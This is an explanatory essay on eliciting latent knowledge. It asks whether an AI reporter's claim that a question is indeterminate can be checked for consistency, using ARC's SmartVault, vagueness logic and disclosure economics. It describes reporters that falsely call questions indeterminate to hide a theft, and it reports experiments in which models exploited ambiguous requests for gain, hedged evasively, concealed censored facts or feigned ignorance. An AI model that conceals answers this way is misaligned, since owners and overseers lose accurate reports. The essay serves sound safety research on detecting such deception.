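# Can an AI's claim that a question has no determinate answer be checked for consistency?

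## What does a reporter claim when it calls a question indeterminate?

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI model to honestly report the information it holds when people ask ordinary questions. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that predicts the world well must hold a good deal of information about it, including some about things no human can observe. Work on the problem mostly assumes that the questions have right answers. Some don't, because human words do not cover every possible arrangement of matter, and a powerful system may create arrangements that nobody has had to describe before. An honest model needs to be able to answer "indeterminate" to such questions, but a model could also give that answer to conceal information. People who cannot inspect the facts can still check whether the answer is consistent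 with the model's other answers.

### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the standard illustration, the SmartVault. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its owner cannot operate the actuators, so an AI does. At the AI's core is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve.

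The weakness is that some sequence of actions might tamper with the camera or let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and the footage would look just as good. Yet a predictor that gets this footage right must represent the tampering or the swap somewhere in its computation. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on easy situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope that it will keep answering honestly in hard ones.

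That training could produce two very different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each model the world as a Bayes net, a web of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. The *direct translator* maps the predictor's variables onto the human's. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, and the human thinks in terms of "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which of those places they fall in. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor's model. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

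The two reporters give different answers only when somebody makes the camera show something false. They agree on the training data, because the people who labelled it could see what was going on. They therefore get the same loss (the error score that training drives down), and the data doesn't determine which one training will produce. Labelling mistakes favour the unwanted reporter, the human simulator, because it copies them and so scores better.

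### Where the translation runs out

Direct translation requires human concepts that correspond to the predictor's. In an *ontology mismatch*, the two sets of concepts do not line up. In the standard example, people think in terms of solid bodies while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, but Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, where the two sets of concepts can't be described as higher and lower levels of the same model. They admit in a footnote that they cannot precisely specify what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist.

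A mismatch alone does not leave a question without an answer. Turning coordinates into "inside the SmartVault" works perfectly well. Trouble starts when the predictor describes a situation that the human concept never had to sort. Suppose that over several years someone takes carbon atoms out of the diamond, a few at a time, and puts lab-grown carbon in their place until half the stone is new. The stone never leaves its pedestal and never looks any different. The old carbon has left the building. The predictor has followed every atom. Is the diamond still in the vault? (Christiano and his co-authors mention the atom-by-atom swap in passing, as an untypical kind of robbery; stopping halfway makes it more awkward still.)

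The chemical definition of diamond does not help much with the half-replaced stone. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the same difficulty, uses diamond as its example because the material seems to have a crisp definition: carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. By that definition, the half-replaced stone is as much diamond as it ever was. But the owner wants to know about one particular stone, and a definition of the material gives no rule for how much of a stone can change before it becomes a different one. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the ARC report, describes two similar cases: a diamond ground to dust that stays in the vault, and a diamond split in two with both halves inside.

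We can always make the question precise by stipulating what its words mean. A *sharpening* is a stipulation under which every full description of the facts yields a yes or a no. Under one sharpening, a stone stays the same stone as long as it changes gradually and remains a stone throughout, so the answer is yes. Under another, it stays the same stone only while it keeps at least nine tenths of its original atoms, so the answer is no. Both are *admissible*, meaning that they respect how people use the words, including in clear cases. For example, both give a yes for an untouched stone and a no for a fake slipped in overnight. A third sharpening, under which the diamond is in the vault whenever the camera shows a diamond, is just as precise but is not admissible, because it gives a yes for the fake.

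A question is indeterminate when, with all the facts fixed, some admissible ways of making its words precise (sharpenings) give the answer yes and others give no. So a reporter that outputs "indeterminate" claims that no further fact about the vault would settle the question, and that someone who uses the words properly could answer either way. Since these are claims about the diamond and the English language, the label can be false.

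The second claim depends on what people want the words for. *Implications of automated ontology identification* describes a paragliding event that distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots until a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without the local licence. The organisers had several sensible ways to classify this pilot and chose among them according to their goals. In the discussion beneath the piece, a defender of its argument imagines a machine that mirror-images things atom by atom. Nobody would mind if it did this to the diamond, but a mirror-imaged dog would look healthy and then starve, because its biochemistry could not use any food on Earth. The defender concludes that a system cannot know where to stop extending a concept unless it understands human values. That may be too strong, since the dog seems to show that "Is it healthy?" was a poor question more than that it had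 no answer. But the narrower point holds for the vault, where physics alone does not determine which sharpenings are admissible. A jeweller who cares about weight and clarity might find the half-replaced stone no puzzle, while an heir who wants the stone her grandmother wore would.

### Four outputs, and a fifth situation

A reporter needs one output for when it doesn't know where the diamond is and another for when there is no fact to know. *Ignorance* means the reporter lacks facts that would settle the question. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how probable "yes" is, given the reporter's information, under each of the two sharpenings above.

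| What the reporter's information supports | Gradual change allowed | Nine tenths of the atoms required | Honest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has touched the stone | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A thief has swapped the whole stone for a fake | 0 | 0 | No |
| Even odds: untouched, or swapped for a fake | 0.5 | 0.5 | I don't know |
| Someone has gradually replaced half the carbon | 1 | 0 | Indeterminate |
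| Even odds: untouched, or half replaced | 1 | 0.5 | Either yes or indeterminate; I don't know which |

An interviewer who asked only for a single probability could hear "about a half" in both the third and fourth situations. The third calls for another sensor, but in the fourth a sensor would waste money, and the owner has to decide what she meant.

In the last row, ignorance and indeterminacy occur together. A reporter that can give only one of the four outputs cannot report both, and "indeterminate" would claim too much, since there is an even chance that the answer is a plain yes. Some ignorance does not cause this problem. If the reporter cannot tell whether the thief replaced 45 or 55 per cent of the stone, "indeterminate" is still correct, because the two sharpenings disagree either way.

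The label "indeterminate" also does not distinguish good reporters from bad ones. When the replacement is invisible, the camera shows an ordinary diamond, so the human simulator answers "yes" and only the direct translator answers "indeterminate". A true "indeterminate" about a change that no human could have seen is fairly good evidence that the reporter is using the predictor's information. An auditor, the person or system that checks the reporter, therefore cannot treat the label as suspect in every case.

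### What ARC left out

Christiano and colleagues did not have to deal with this, because they set border cases aside. They pursue what they call "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. This excludes definitional ambiguity and concepts that people do not yet have.

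The same restriction applies to their test for failure. Their method is a game in which a builder proposes a way of training the reporter and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Showing that the answer is unambiguously wrong usually requires a concrete fact and a central example. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it qualifies, but replacing its atoms one by one over many years does not.

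They have decent reasons for this. Every training method they examined already fails on plain cases, so there was no need to argue about subtle ones. They also think that narrow answers may be enough for safety: once it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, and nobody needs a fine verdict on the borderline. (Where they do discuss border cases, such as a chair replaced piece by piece or a strawberry built from scratch, they care about how the thing came to be there more than about what to call it.)

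This rule is sensible for research, but it works differently for judging a reporter in use. In the game, the breaker stipulates what happened in the vault, and both players can see whether the case is borderline. The owner of a real vault sees only a diamond on a screen and the word "indeterminate" beside it. If she accepts the word, the reporter can no longer fail on that question. Allowing the reporter to answer "indeterminate" therefore lets it decide first which questions it can be faulted on. This is an inference from ARC's rules, and no one has measured it.

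Training has the same gap. In Christiano and colleagues' sketch of the training code, the human is supposed to ask only questions that she thinks have an unambiguous answer, so the reporter would hardly ever be trained on a question for which "indeterminate" was correct. One remedy they suggest for labelling errors is to penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative. The reporter could then answer "indeterminate" without penalty whenever the human judge was unsure, whatever the reason. A designer could add borderline cases to the training set, but only those that people can recognise as borderline.

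A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* replies to this worry that a true answer need not exist for every case. It is enough, the commenter argues, if the reporter recognises easy cases, solves some hard but unambiguous ones, and says "ambiguous" to the rest, because a planner that accepts only a "yes" can still steer towards futures in which the diamond is plainly safe. Under this policy, a reporter that says "indeterminate" when it should say "no" does little harm, since the planner rejects the plan either way. But if many good plans leave something borderline, the planner will reject those too, and an owner who keeps losing good plans to the label will be tempted to start accepting plans that carry it. The same commenter concedes that there might be no test for which cases are ambiguous. Another commenter points to a large set of situations in which it is perfectly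 clear what it would mean for the diamond to be there, although humans cannot tell whether it is, and a false label would do the most damage in these situations.

Suppose a thief has swapped the whole stone for a fake, the predictor represents the swap, and the reporter replies that the answer depends on what one means by "the diamond". This is a *strategic indeterminacy claim*: an indeterminacy label that the reporter gives because it serves the reporter, even though its own information supports a determinate answer. The reporter does not need anything like a plan; it may be enough that training rewarded the label in awkward cases. A reporter can also give the same false label in good faith because it learned too loose an idea of which sharpenings people would accept. Evidence that the label is false is not enough to distinguish a strategic claim from a good-faith mistake.

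An auditor who does not know what is in the vault has to rely on *consistency checks*, which test whether several of a model's outputs jointly obey a rule. Once the auditor knows what a true label of "indeterminate" would require of the other answers, they can compare the label with what the reporter says under each sharpening, when someone rephrases the question or breaks it into smaller ones, and when only "yes" and "no" are allowed. They can also compare it with the activations inside the model.

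## Why would a reporter make the claim falsely, and has anything like it been seen?

Concealment, honest error and the imitation of a puzzled human can all produce a false "indeterminate" about the swapped diamond.

A reporter that conceals gives the label "indeterminate" because answering "no" would lead to a worse outcome for it. During training, owners who heard "no" may have cancelled the plan and lowered the system's score, while owners who heard "indeterminate" did neither. Only concealment is strategic, because only then does the label depend on the reward it earns. If the rewards changed and the vault stayed the same, the reporter's answer would change.

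In honest error, the reporter translates the predictor's facts but accepts too many sharpenings, perhaps including one on which any stone that looks right counts as "the diamond". Or it might never have learned to distinguish "indeterminate" from "I don't know". Training could easily cause this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a grading prompt that describes two good reasons for not answering directly, that the model doesn't know or that the question has several readings, but has the grader give a single verdict of abstention or no abstention. That may be enough for the paper's purpose, but a reporter trained on such verdicts would score the same for saying "indeterminate" as for saying "I don't know", so it wouldn't learn to distinguish them.

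The human simulator can falsely answer "indeterminate" without translating anything. Suppose the thief is clumsy, and for one second the camera shows two stones on the pedestal. A viewer would hardly know how to describe this. If the people who labelled the training data marked such clips "indeterminate", the human simulator will do the same, even if the second stone is a reflection and nobody has touched the diamond. One of ARC's suggestions for cleaning up training data could make this worse. Christiano and colleagues propose an AI critic that points out how a human labeller might be mistaken, and they accept that the labeller will often end up making no judgement. Dropping those cases does no harm, but labelling them "indeterminate" would teach the reporter that the label means "a human would be unsure".

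All three harm the owner in the same way, because the label leads her to believe that there is nothing to find, so she stops looking. But they need different remedies. Better examples of the concept might correct an honest error and do nothing about concealment, which would continue for as long as it benefited the reporter.

### What the label is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how making the claim falsely could benefit the reporter. Suppose the true answer is "no", which is unwelcome, and the reporter scores 0 for giving it. If it lies and says "yes", it scores 1 if the owner believes it and loses 5 if she catches the lie, which she does 30 per cent of the time. Lying then scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 on average, so a reporter that can answer only "yes" or "no" does better by telling the truth.

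If the reporter can also say that a question has no determinate answer, and the owner excuses that claim, the reporter earns 0.4 for making it. That is less than a successful lie about the answer earns, but the owner cannot catch a false claim of this kind, so on average the reporter does better by making it than by either lying about the answer or telling the truth.

The result does not depend on the 30 per cent figure. If the owner catches a share *p* of lies, a lie is worth 1 − 6*p* to the reporter. Without the label, lying is worthwhile only when *p* is below one in six. With the label available, lying is the best choice only when *p* is below one in ten, and above that the reporter does better by using the label. So an owner who improves her lie detection from 5 per cent to 30 will see the lies disappear and may take this as a success, when the reporter has only switched from "yes" to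 "indeterminate".

She could instead cancel the plan whenever she hears the label, exactly as she would after a "no", and also send someone to inspect the vault. If the inspection slightly lowers the reporter's reward for using the label, say to −0.1, the truth, at 0, is the best option again.

### Ambiguity as an alarm

ARC set borderline cases aside partly because, if it is ambiguous whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. The same reasoning supports having the owner treat "indeterminate" as "no" whenever the answer would normally be a plain "yes".

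The rule also lets the vault's owner drop the question of whether the stone is the same and ask why it looks as it did yesterday. That question has a definite answer whether a thief swapped the stone or someone gradually replaced half its carbon. ARC gives a similar example of a chair that someone replaces piece by piece within a minute. It may be unclear whether the result is the same chair, but it would be unambiguously wrong to explain its unchanged look by saying that nothing had happened to it.

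The argument works better for some questions than for others. It suits "alive" well, since a person is neither clearly alive nor clearly dead only in very unusual circumstances. But Christiano and colleagues put "happy" on the same list, and many people are neither clearly happy nor clearly unhappy on an ordinary day, so an alarm that went off for all of them would be useless.

Even for the diamond, the policy has a drawback, because honest labels earn −0.1 too. "Indeterminate" is true of the half-replaced stone, for example, but a "yes" is hard to fault because it holds under one admissible sharpening. If the owner faults the "yes" only 15 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, which is more than the honest label earns.

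| Output | A thief swapped the stone for a fake | Someone gradually replaced half the carbon |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 (true) | 0 |
| Yes | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Indeterminate, and the owner excuses it | 0.4 | 0.4 (true) |
| Indeterminate, and she treats it as bad news | −0.1 | −0.1 (true) |

If she excuses the label "indeterminate", the reporter does best by giving it in both situations, even though it is false for the fake. If she treats the label as bad news, the reporter tells the truth about the fake but falsely says "yes" about the half-replaced stone. She can't choose a separate policy for each situation, because she doesn't know which one she is in.

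False certainty is already the more common fault in language models. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) classified models' free-form responses to questions, including ambiguous ones, and found that they typically contained an answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Between 80 and 95 per cent of responses contained only an answer, with no refusal or clarifying question. A penalty on honest labels would push models further towards false certainty.

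A check that could tell the columns apart, even unreliably, would serve the owner better than a flat penalty. She could excuse the label unless the check faults it, and penalise a faulted label as heavily as a lie she catches. The reporter would then do better by telling the truth than by using the label falsely if the check faults more than about 7.4 per cent of false labels, and honest labels would stay worthwhile if it faults fewer than about 5.6 per cent of them. In practice the penalty would probably have to be milder, since the reporter could plead that its sharpening was at least arguable. With a penalty of 1 instead of 5, the check must fault about 29 per cent of false labels, and honest labels stay worthwhile if it faults up to about 21 per cent of them.

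### What silence tells a buyer

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, namely what a buyer should infer when a seller could reveal something but says nothing. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that silence "unravels" when disclosure costs nothing and buyers know the seller is informed.

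In a simple example, five sellers each have a diamond, which an appraiser has privately valued at $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000. Buyers know that every seller has an appraisal. If nobody shows one, buyers offer the average, $3,000. The sellers of the two best diamonds gain by showing their appraisals, which lowers the average value of the other three to $2,000. The seller of the $3,000 diamond then gains by showing an appraisal too, the average falls to $1,500, and the seller of the $2,000 diamond does the same. Only the seller of the $1,000 diamond still withholds the appraisal, and buyers correctly infer that this diamond is the worst.

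In 1985, Dye asked what happens when the seller might have nothing to show. Suppose there are five more sellers who have no appraisal and can't prove that they lack one, with stones worth 3 on average. If the sellers of the 1 and the 2 also stay silent, the seven silent sellers have stones worth 18 in total, so buyers offer about 2.57. The seller of the 3 still does better by disclosing, but the other two do better by staying quiet. Buyers discount a silent seller's stone without assuming that it has the lowest possible value. *The Kind of Silence* (2022), which extends the model to firms that report over time, credits Dye with an equation that determines the size of this discount.

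A reporter attached to a strong predictor is like a seller whom everyone knows to be informed. If the predictor can forecast every frame of footage from the vault, "I don't know where the diamond is" sounds suspicious. "Indeterminate" is a more plausible excuse, because even a fully informed reporter can face a question that has no answer. How plausible it is depends on how many such questions there are. Suppose a reporter is asked 1,000 questions and answers "indeterminate" to 50 of them to hide an unwelcome answer. If another 10 are truly borderline, five in six of its "indeterminate" answers are false, and the owner should treat the word almost as a "no". If another 200 are borderline instead, four in five are honest.

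The analogy fails at the first step of unravelling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states that unravelling requires a sender who can prove any true claim. A seller with a fine stone can show the appraisal, but a reporter with good news can only say "yes", and an owner who could verify that answer would hardly need a reporter. Since the "yes" might be a lie, a reporter with good news can't distinguish itself from one with bad news, which is how unravelling would start.

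The owner also has an advantage because "indeterminate" is a claim, whereas silence asserts nothing. Dye's uninformed sellers cannot show that they have no appraisal, but an honest reporter can support its answer by naming one sharpening that gives "yes" and another that gives "no". The owner can then question the reporter about both.

### Models that exploit ambiguity

There seems to be no published experiment in which a model had a determinate answer, stood to gain by withholding it, and could reply that the question had none. Human debaters have avoided answering awkward questions by calling them ambiguous, and models have deliberately underperformed on tests, but neither is a case of a model falsely claiming, for gain, that a question has no determinate answer.

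An experiment from August 2025 comes fairly close. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave language models a goal and then an ambiguous request that conflicted with it. In the simplest version, the model owns a stock of gold rings, pencils or other objects. Its instructions are to keep as many as it can but to comply with the user, who asks for "some". The user means several, so a model that hands over only one is exploiting a loophole.

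Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, about two thirds. Gemini-2.0-Flash also exploited the loophole, while the Qwen models and the versions of Qwen distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave more than one. To rule out misunderstanding, Choi and colleagues separately asked the models whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Every large model tested, including Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini, answered correctly every time.

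A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose result depends on where the reader puts the brackets. Each case appeared twice with the rewards reversed, so a model that always bracketed the same way would score 50 on average, and one that always chose the more rewarding reading would score 100 in the card-game version. Claude-3.7-Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most among the proprietary models, but scored far below 100. In one printed example, it worked out that its card earned 10 points on the reading it reached first, looked for another valid reading, and argued for the one that earned 90. A parallel version about tax law is harder to interpret, because many models, some citing the Laffer curve, predicted that the government would prefer to collect less tax.

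The pencil case is the most relevant to indeterminacy. In its printed explanation, Llama-3.1-70B calls "some" an ambiguous term that can refer to any number of pencils, and gives the user one. Yet when asked directly, the same model answered that "some" meant more than one. It had widened the range of acceptable readings to include one that suited its goal, and a reporter would have to do much the same to defend a false label of indeterminacy.

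This behaviour differs from concealment in several ways, however. The experimenters wrote the selfish goal into the prompt, and the model openly explained what it was doing. It also picked a reading and acted on it, whereas a reporter would say that no reading was right. The models that exploited the loophole didn't respond to the stakes as calculation would suggest. They kept paper clips as readily as sports cars, and gave away one object even when they had 10,000. Choi and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what produced its answer. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

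### Evasion and hidden knowledge

More recently, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) looked for evasive answers in three publicly available models. *Unknown Unknowns* defines "strategic vagueness" as hedging ("it depends", "many factors could be involved") that preserves deniability and avoids any claim that could prove false. They wrote five prompts likely to elicit it and had three people judge the outputs. Each model produced at least one example, though the study deliberately reports no frequencies. The judges saw only the text, so they could not tell whether a model that wrote "it depends" had a definite answer available, and "it depends" is sometimes the correct answer. Wording alone is a poor guide to manipulation. When Srivastav and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect ten kinds of it, including strategic vagueness, the classifiers often flagged harmless answers that merely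 shared a style or vocabulary with manipulative ones.

Censored models provide better evidence that models withhold information they have. Chinese developers train their openly released models to avoid certain political subjects, and Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested some of these models on 90 questions about them. The models refused, deflected or stated falsehoods, but occasionally answered correctly. One Qwen3 model gave 26 per cent of the relevant facts over ten attempts per question. After further training on honesty in unrelated matters, it gave 73 per cent. That training contained none of the facts, so the model must have had them already. Casademunt and colleagues deliberately chose questions that drew false answers, so the figures do not measure how often such models mislead people in general.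 They do show that training can make a model conceal information without the model planning to. The study did not count whether any of the deflections claimed that the question had no definite answer.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026) tested whether a model's concealment is strategic. The model plays a trader who has acted on a confidential merger tip and must then tell a manager whether it received non-public information. The experiment varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When no money depended on the answer, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in a Gemma model, and 13 points higher in a Qwen model, if the manager did not know. So the preference depended partly on whether the answer could mislead anyone, although the size of the effect varied with the framing and a follow-up on the wording was inconclusive. The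 concealing answer was a flat "No", which is an ordinary lie rather than a false claim that the question has no determinate answer.

Feigned ignorance is closer to the false label, since the model avoids answering by saying "I don't know" instead of "indeterminate". *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists it among the ways models refuse, with the example of a model that claims it can't recall what evolution is. That claim is easier to expose than a false "indeterminate", because everybody knows that the model has read about evolution.

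Some scoring rules already excuse answers of this sort. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, has a strict version that runs each prompt ten times and records a lie if the model lies even once. If it never lies, a majority vote decides between "honest" and "evasion or refusal", so a model that evaded the question all ten times would not be recorded as lying. That is fair to a model that declines to answer, but a false "indeterminate" is a false statement. A scorer who counted it as evasion would be giving it the excused payoff of 0.4 in the example above.

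However, models can also be clumsy at hiding information. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) had them play The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word and must hint at it without giving it away. In one four-player set-up, GPT-5 players who knew the word never won against a GPT-5 chameleon, though they could have won 23 per cent of the time by ignoring the word. But GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and giving a one-word label takes less skill than giving a good hint.

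Studies of ambiguity mostly test whether models notice it. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested four models on 30 business scenarios to see how well they detected ambiguity and whether they went along with a manager's flawed instructions. It is a different problem when a model claims to find ambiguity in a clear question because the claim suits it.

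Part of the design for a direct test already exists. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions in two forms, one with the correct option present and one with a wrong option in its place. Comparing results on the two forms distinguishes models that abstain when they should answer from models that answer when they should abstain. A test of indeterminacy labels could pair clear questions with borderline ones in the same way, confirm beforehand that the model has the relevant information, and then vary the penalty for an unwelcome answer. If the model applied the label to clear questions more often as the penalty rose, that would suggest concealment. Honest errors should not change with the penalty alone, and a human simulator's labels should depend on how puzzling the footage looks to a person.

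## What must be true of the other answers if the claim is right?

A reporter that calls a question indeterminate limits what it can consistently say about other questions. If it is indeterminate whether the diamond is in the vault, it can't be plainly false that the diamond is missing. Philosophers who study vagueness, which leaves some cases of words like "bald" and "heap" unsettled, have worked out many of these commitments but disagree about several. An auditor needs to know which commitments hold on every account, because a reporter shouldn't fail a check for taking one side in a philosophical dispute.

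### True on every sharpening

The idea that a question is indeterminate when admissible sharpenings disagree comes from *supervaluationism*, a theory of vagueness. Its classic statement is *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, by the philosopher Kit Fine (1975). Fine regards vagueness as a gap in meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. Suppose we stipulate that numbers above 15 are "nice", that numbers below 13 are not, and nothing else. The question of whether 14 is nice then has no answer. We could close the gap by deciding that 14 is nice or by deciding that it isn't. Either decision would add to the word's meaning without changing what we had already stipulated, and 16 would be nice under both.

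Fine proposes, roughly, that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the language completely precise, and false if it is false on every one. If it is true on some and false on others, it is neither true nor false.

If "indefinite" is treated as a third truth value, a truth table cannot always determine the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. Fine gives the example of a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing is both. Now suppose the blob is also borderline small. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, since we could sharpen both words so that the blob clearly satisfied them. Each compound joins two indefinite sentences with "and", yet one is false and the other is indefinite, so no truth table can give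 both results. Anyone who moves the boundary of "red" has to move the boundary of "pink" with it, and a truth table leaves out that connection.

### Rules for the labels

We can derive rules for the reporter's labels by checking each admissible sharpening. Any sharpening that gives "yes" to a question gives "no" to its negation. If the sharpenings split on the question, they therefore split on the negation too, and the reporter must label both "indeterminate". A reporter that answers "indeterminate" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" and "no" to "Is it false that the diamond is in the vault?" breaks this rule.

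"Either the diamond is in the vault or it isn't" must get a "yes", even when neither half does, because every sharpening makes one half true. Many people find this odd. Fine compares it with the ambiguous sentence "John went to the bank", said when John has gone fishing. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever kind of bank we mean, as long as we mean the same kind both times.

The rule that constrains a reporter most comes from entailment. If P entails Q, every sharpening that makes P true also makes Q true. So if P is determinately true, Q is too, and if P is indeterminate, Q can't be determinately false. The same holds for several premises taken together. If the reporter agrees that the diamond was in the vault yesterday and that nothing has entered, left or changed since, it can't say it's indeterminate whether the diamond is there today. To stay consistent while falsely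 calling a question indeterminate, a reporter has to withhold a "yes" from at least one claim in every set that would settle the question.

Two indeterminate claims can have a determinately false conjunction. It may be indeterminate whether the stone with half its carbon replaced is the owner's diamond, and indeterminate whether it is a different stone, but it is determinately false that it is both. In general, the conjunction of two indeterminate claims may be indeterminate or false but never true, and their disjunction may be indeterminate or true but never false. Knowing that both claims are indeterminate doesn't settle which, so an auditor also has to know how they are connected.

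Some arguments that look equally safe would lead an auditor to reject an honest report. For example, an auditor might argue that if the diamond is in the vault, the question has the determinate answer "yes", and if it isn't, the determinate answer "no". Either it is or it isn't, so the question has a determinate answer and the label "indeterminate" is false. By this argument, every use of "indeterminate" would be false, whatever had happened in the vault.

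On Fine's account, anyone who asserts that the diamond is in the vault is committed to its determinately being there. But the conditional "if it is there, then it is determinately there" is not true of a borderline case, so the auditor can't use it as a premise. Cobreros (2011) explains in *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* that supervaluationist logic matches classical logic until the language contains a word like "definitely", and then some classical patterns of inference have counterexamples. These patterns include argument by cases and contraposition. Because contraposition can fail, a reporter that denies the diamond is determinately in the vault need not deny that it is in the vault.

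Critics count these failures against the theory. Williamson (2018) says in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning* that Delia Graff Fara showed they arise even without a word like "determinate", if we judge reasoning against background assumptions and not by logical form alone. The auditor's safest course is to ask about the stone and keep "determinate" out of the premises.

Gradual change can make consistent answers look inconsistent in a similar way. Imagine a hundred stones, each with one per cent more of its carbon replaced than the last. Every sharpening of "same diamond" puts a boundary somewhere in the series, so "at some point it stops being the same diamond" is true. But different sharpenings put the boundary in different places, so no percentage is determinately the boundary. A reporter can therefore consistently accept the general claim and decline to name a percentage. The Stanford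 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) records the natural objection that a truth of the form "there is some point" ought to have at least one true instance.

### Adding uncertainty about the facts

These rules assume that the reporter knows what happened. Usually it will be unsure, and then it must track both which situation is actual and how each sharpening classifies that situation. *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, a work on the logic of vague judgements, separates the objective state of a world from the ways of extending it to make language precise. Only the objective state needs a probability here, because the answer is "yes" or "no" once we fix the situation and the sharpening.

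Take two sharpenings, and let the probability of "yes" be *a* under one and *b* under the other. The auditor wants to know the probability of a split, meaning that the actual situation gets "yes" under exactly one of them. Let *x* be the probability that it gets "yes" under both. Then it gets "yes" under the first alone with probability *a* − *x*, and under the second alone with probability *b* − *x*, so

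probability of a split = *a* + *b* − 2*x*.

The reporter's two answers don't determine *x*, but they limit it. It can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*, or one of the remainders would be negative. This largest value of *x* gives the smallest possible split, |*a* − *b*|. *x* must also be at least 0, and it must be at least *a* + *b* − 1 because the probability of at least one "yes", *a* + *b* − *x*, can't exceed 1. The smallest value of *x* that meets both conditions gives the largest possible split, which is the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*.

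Suppose "the diamond is in the vault" can be sharpened to mean either that some of the stone is still there or that all of it is. Suppose also that the reporter's information about the diamond supports the following probabilities.

| What happened to the stone | Probability | Some of it remains | All of it remains | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched it | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
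| Someone replaced half of it | 0.5 | Yes | No | Indeterminate |
| It has gone | 0.3 | No | No | No |

"Some of the stone remains" gets a probability of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and "all of it remains" gets 0.2. From these two figures alone, the probability of a split lies between 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so a reporter that put the probability of indeterminacy at 0.9 would be within the limits.

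But if all of the stone remains, some of it does, so every situation that gets "yes" for "all" also gets "yes" for "some". This means *x* must be 0.2, and the probability of a split is 0.9 − 0.4, or exactly 0.5. For the reporter's claim of 0.9 to be right, *x* would have to be 0, which would mean a probability of 0.2 that the whole stone is in the vault and no part of it is. An auditor who put the two numbers into the general formula without using the entailment would miss this and accept the claim.

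The false figure would also mislead the owner about theft. If a split has probability 0.9 and *x* is 0, only 0.1 is left for a plain "no", when the true figure is 0.3. The reporter could make its answers consistent by raising "some of the stone remains" from 0.7 to 0.9 and giving the probability of a split as 0.7, but "no" would still get only 0.1. It would also then be giving a false answer to a precise question about carbon, which it couldn't excuse by saying that the words are unclear.

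### When the same numbers fit ignorance and indeterminacy

The limits are tight when *a* and *b* are both close to 0 or both close to 1. If the reporter is nearly sure that a thief swapped the stone, and so gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 on each sharpening, the probability of a split is at most 0.04. At *a* = *b* = 0.5, however, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

Two sharpenings illustrate how the extremes arise. The earlier one allows gradual change as long as the stone remains a stone. Under the other, the diamond is in the vault if most of the original carbon is there, in whatever form. If the reporter thinks it equally likely that nobody touched the stone and that a thief took it, "yes" has a probability of 0.5 under each sharpening. But the two sharpenings give the same answer in both cases, so the reporter is uncertain only because it doesn't know what happened.

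Now suppose that the reporter has ruled out both of those situations and thinks it equally likely that someone gradually replaced all the carbon and that someone ground the diamond to dust and left the dust in the vault. If the carbon was replaced, the gradual-change sharpening gives "yes" and the carbon sharpening gives "no". If the diamond was ground to dust, the answers are reversed. Each sharpening again gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, but their answers differ in both situations, so "indeterminate" is certainly the right label. The reporter still doesn't know what happened to the stone, but finding out wouldn't settle the owner's question.

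So the auditor has to ask for a third number, the probability that the two sharpenings disagree in this case. Together with *a* and *b*, it determines *x* and everything else. But this probability is also the claim in dispute, and at *a* = *b* = 0.5 a dishonest reporter can give any figure without contradicting itself. The reporter also has to be able to support its figure with situations, such as the dust, in which the sharpenings would disagree.

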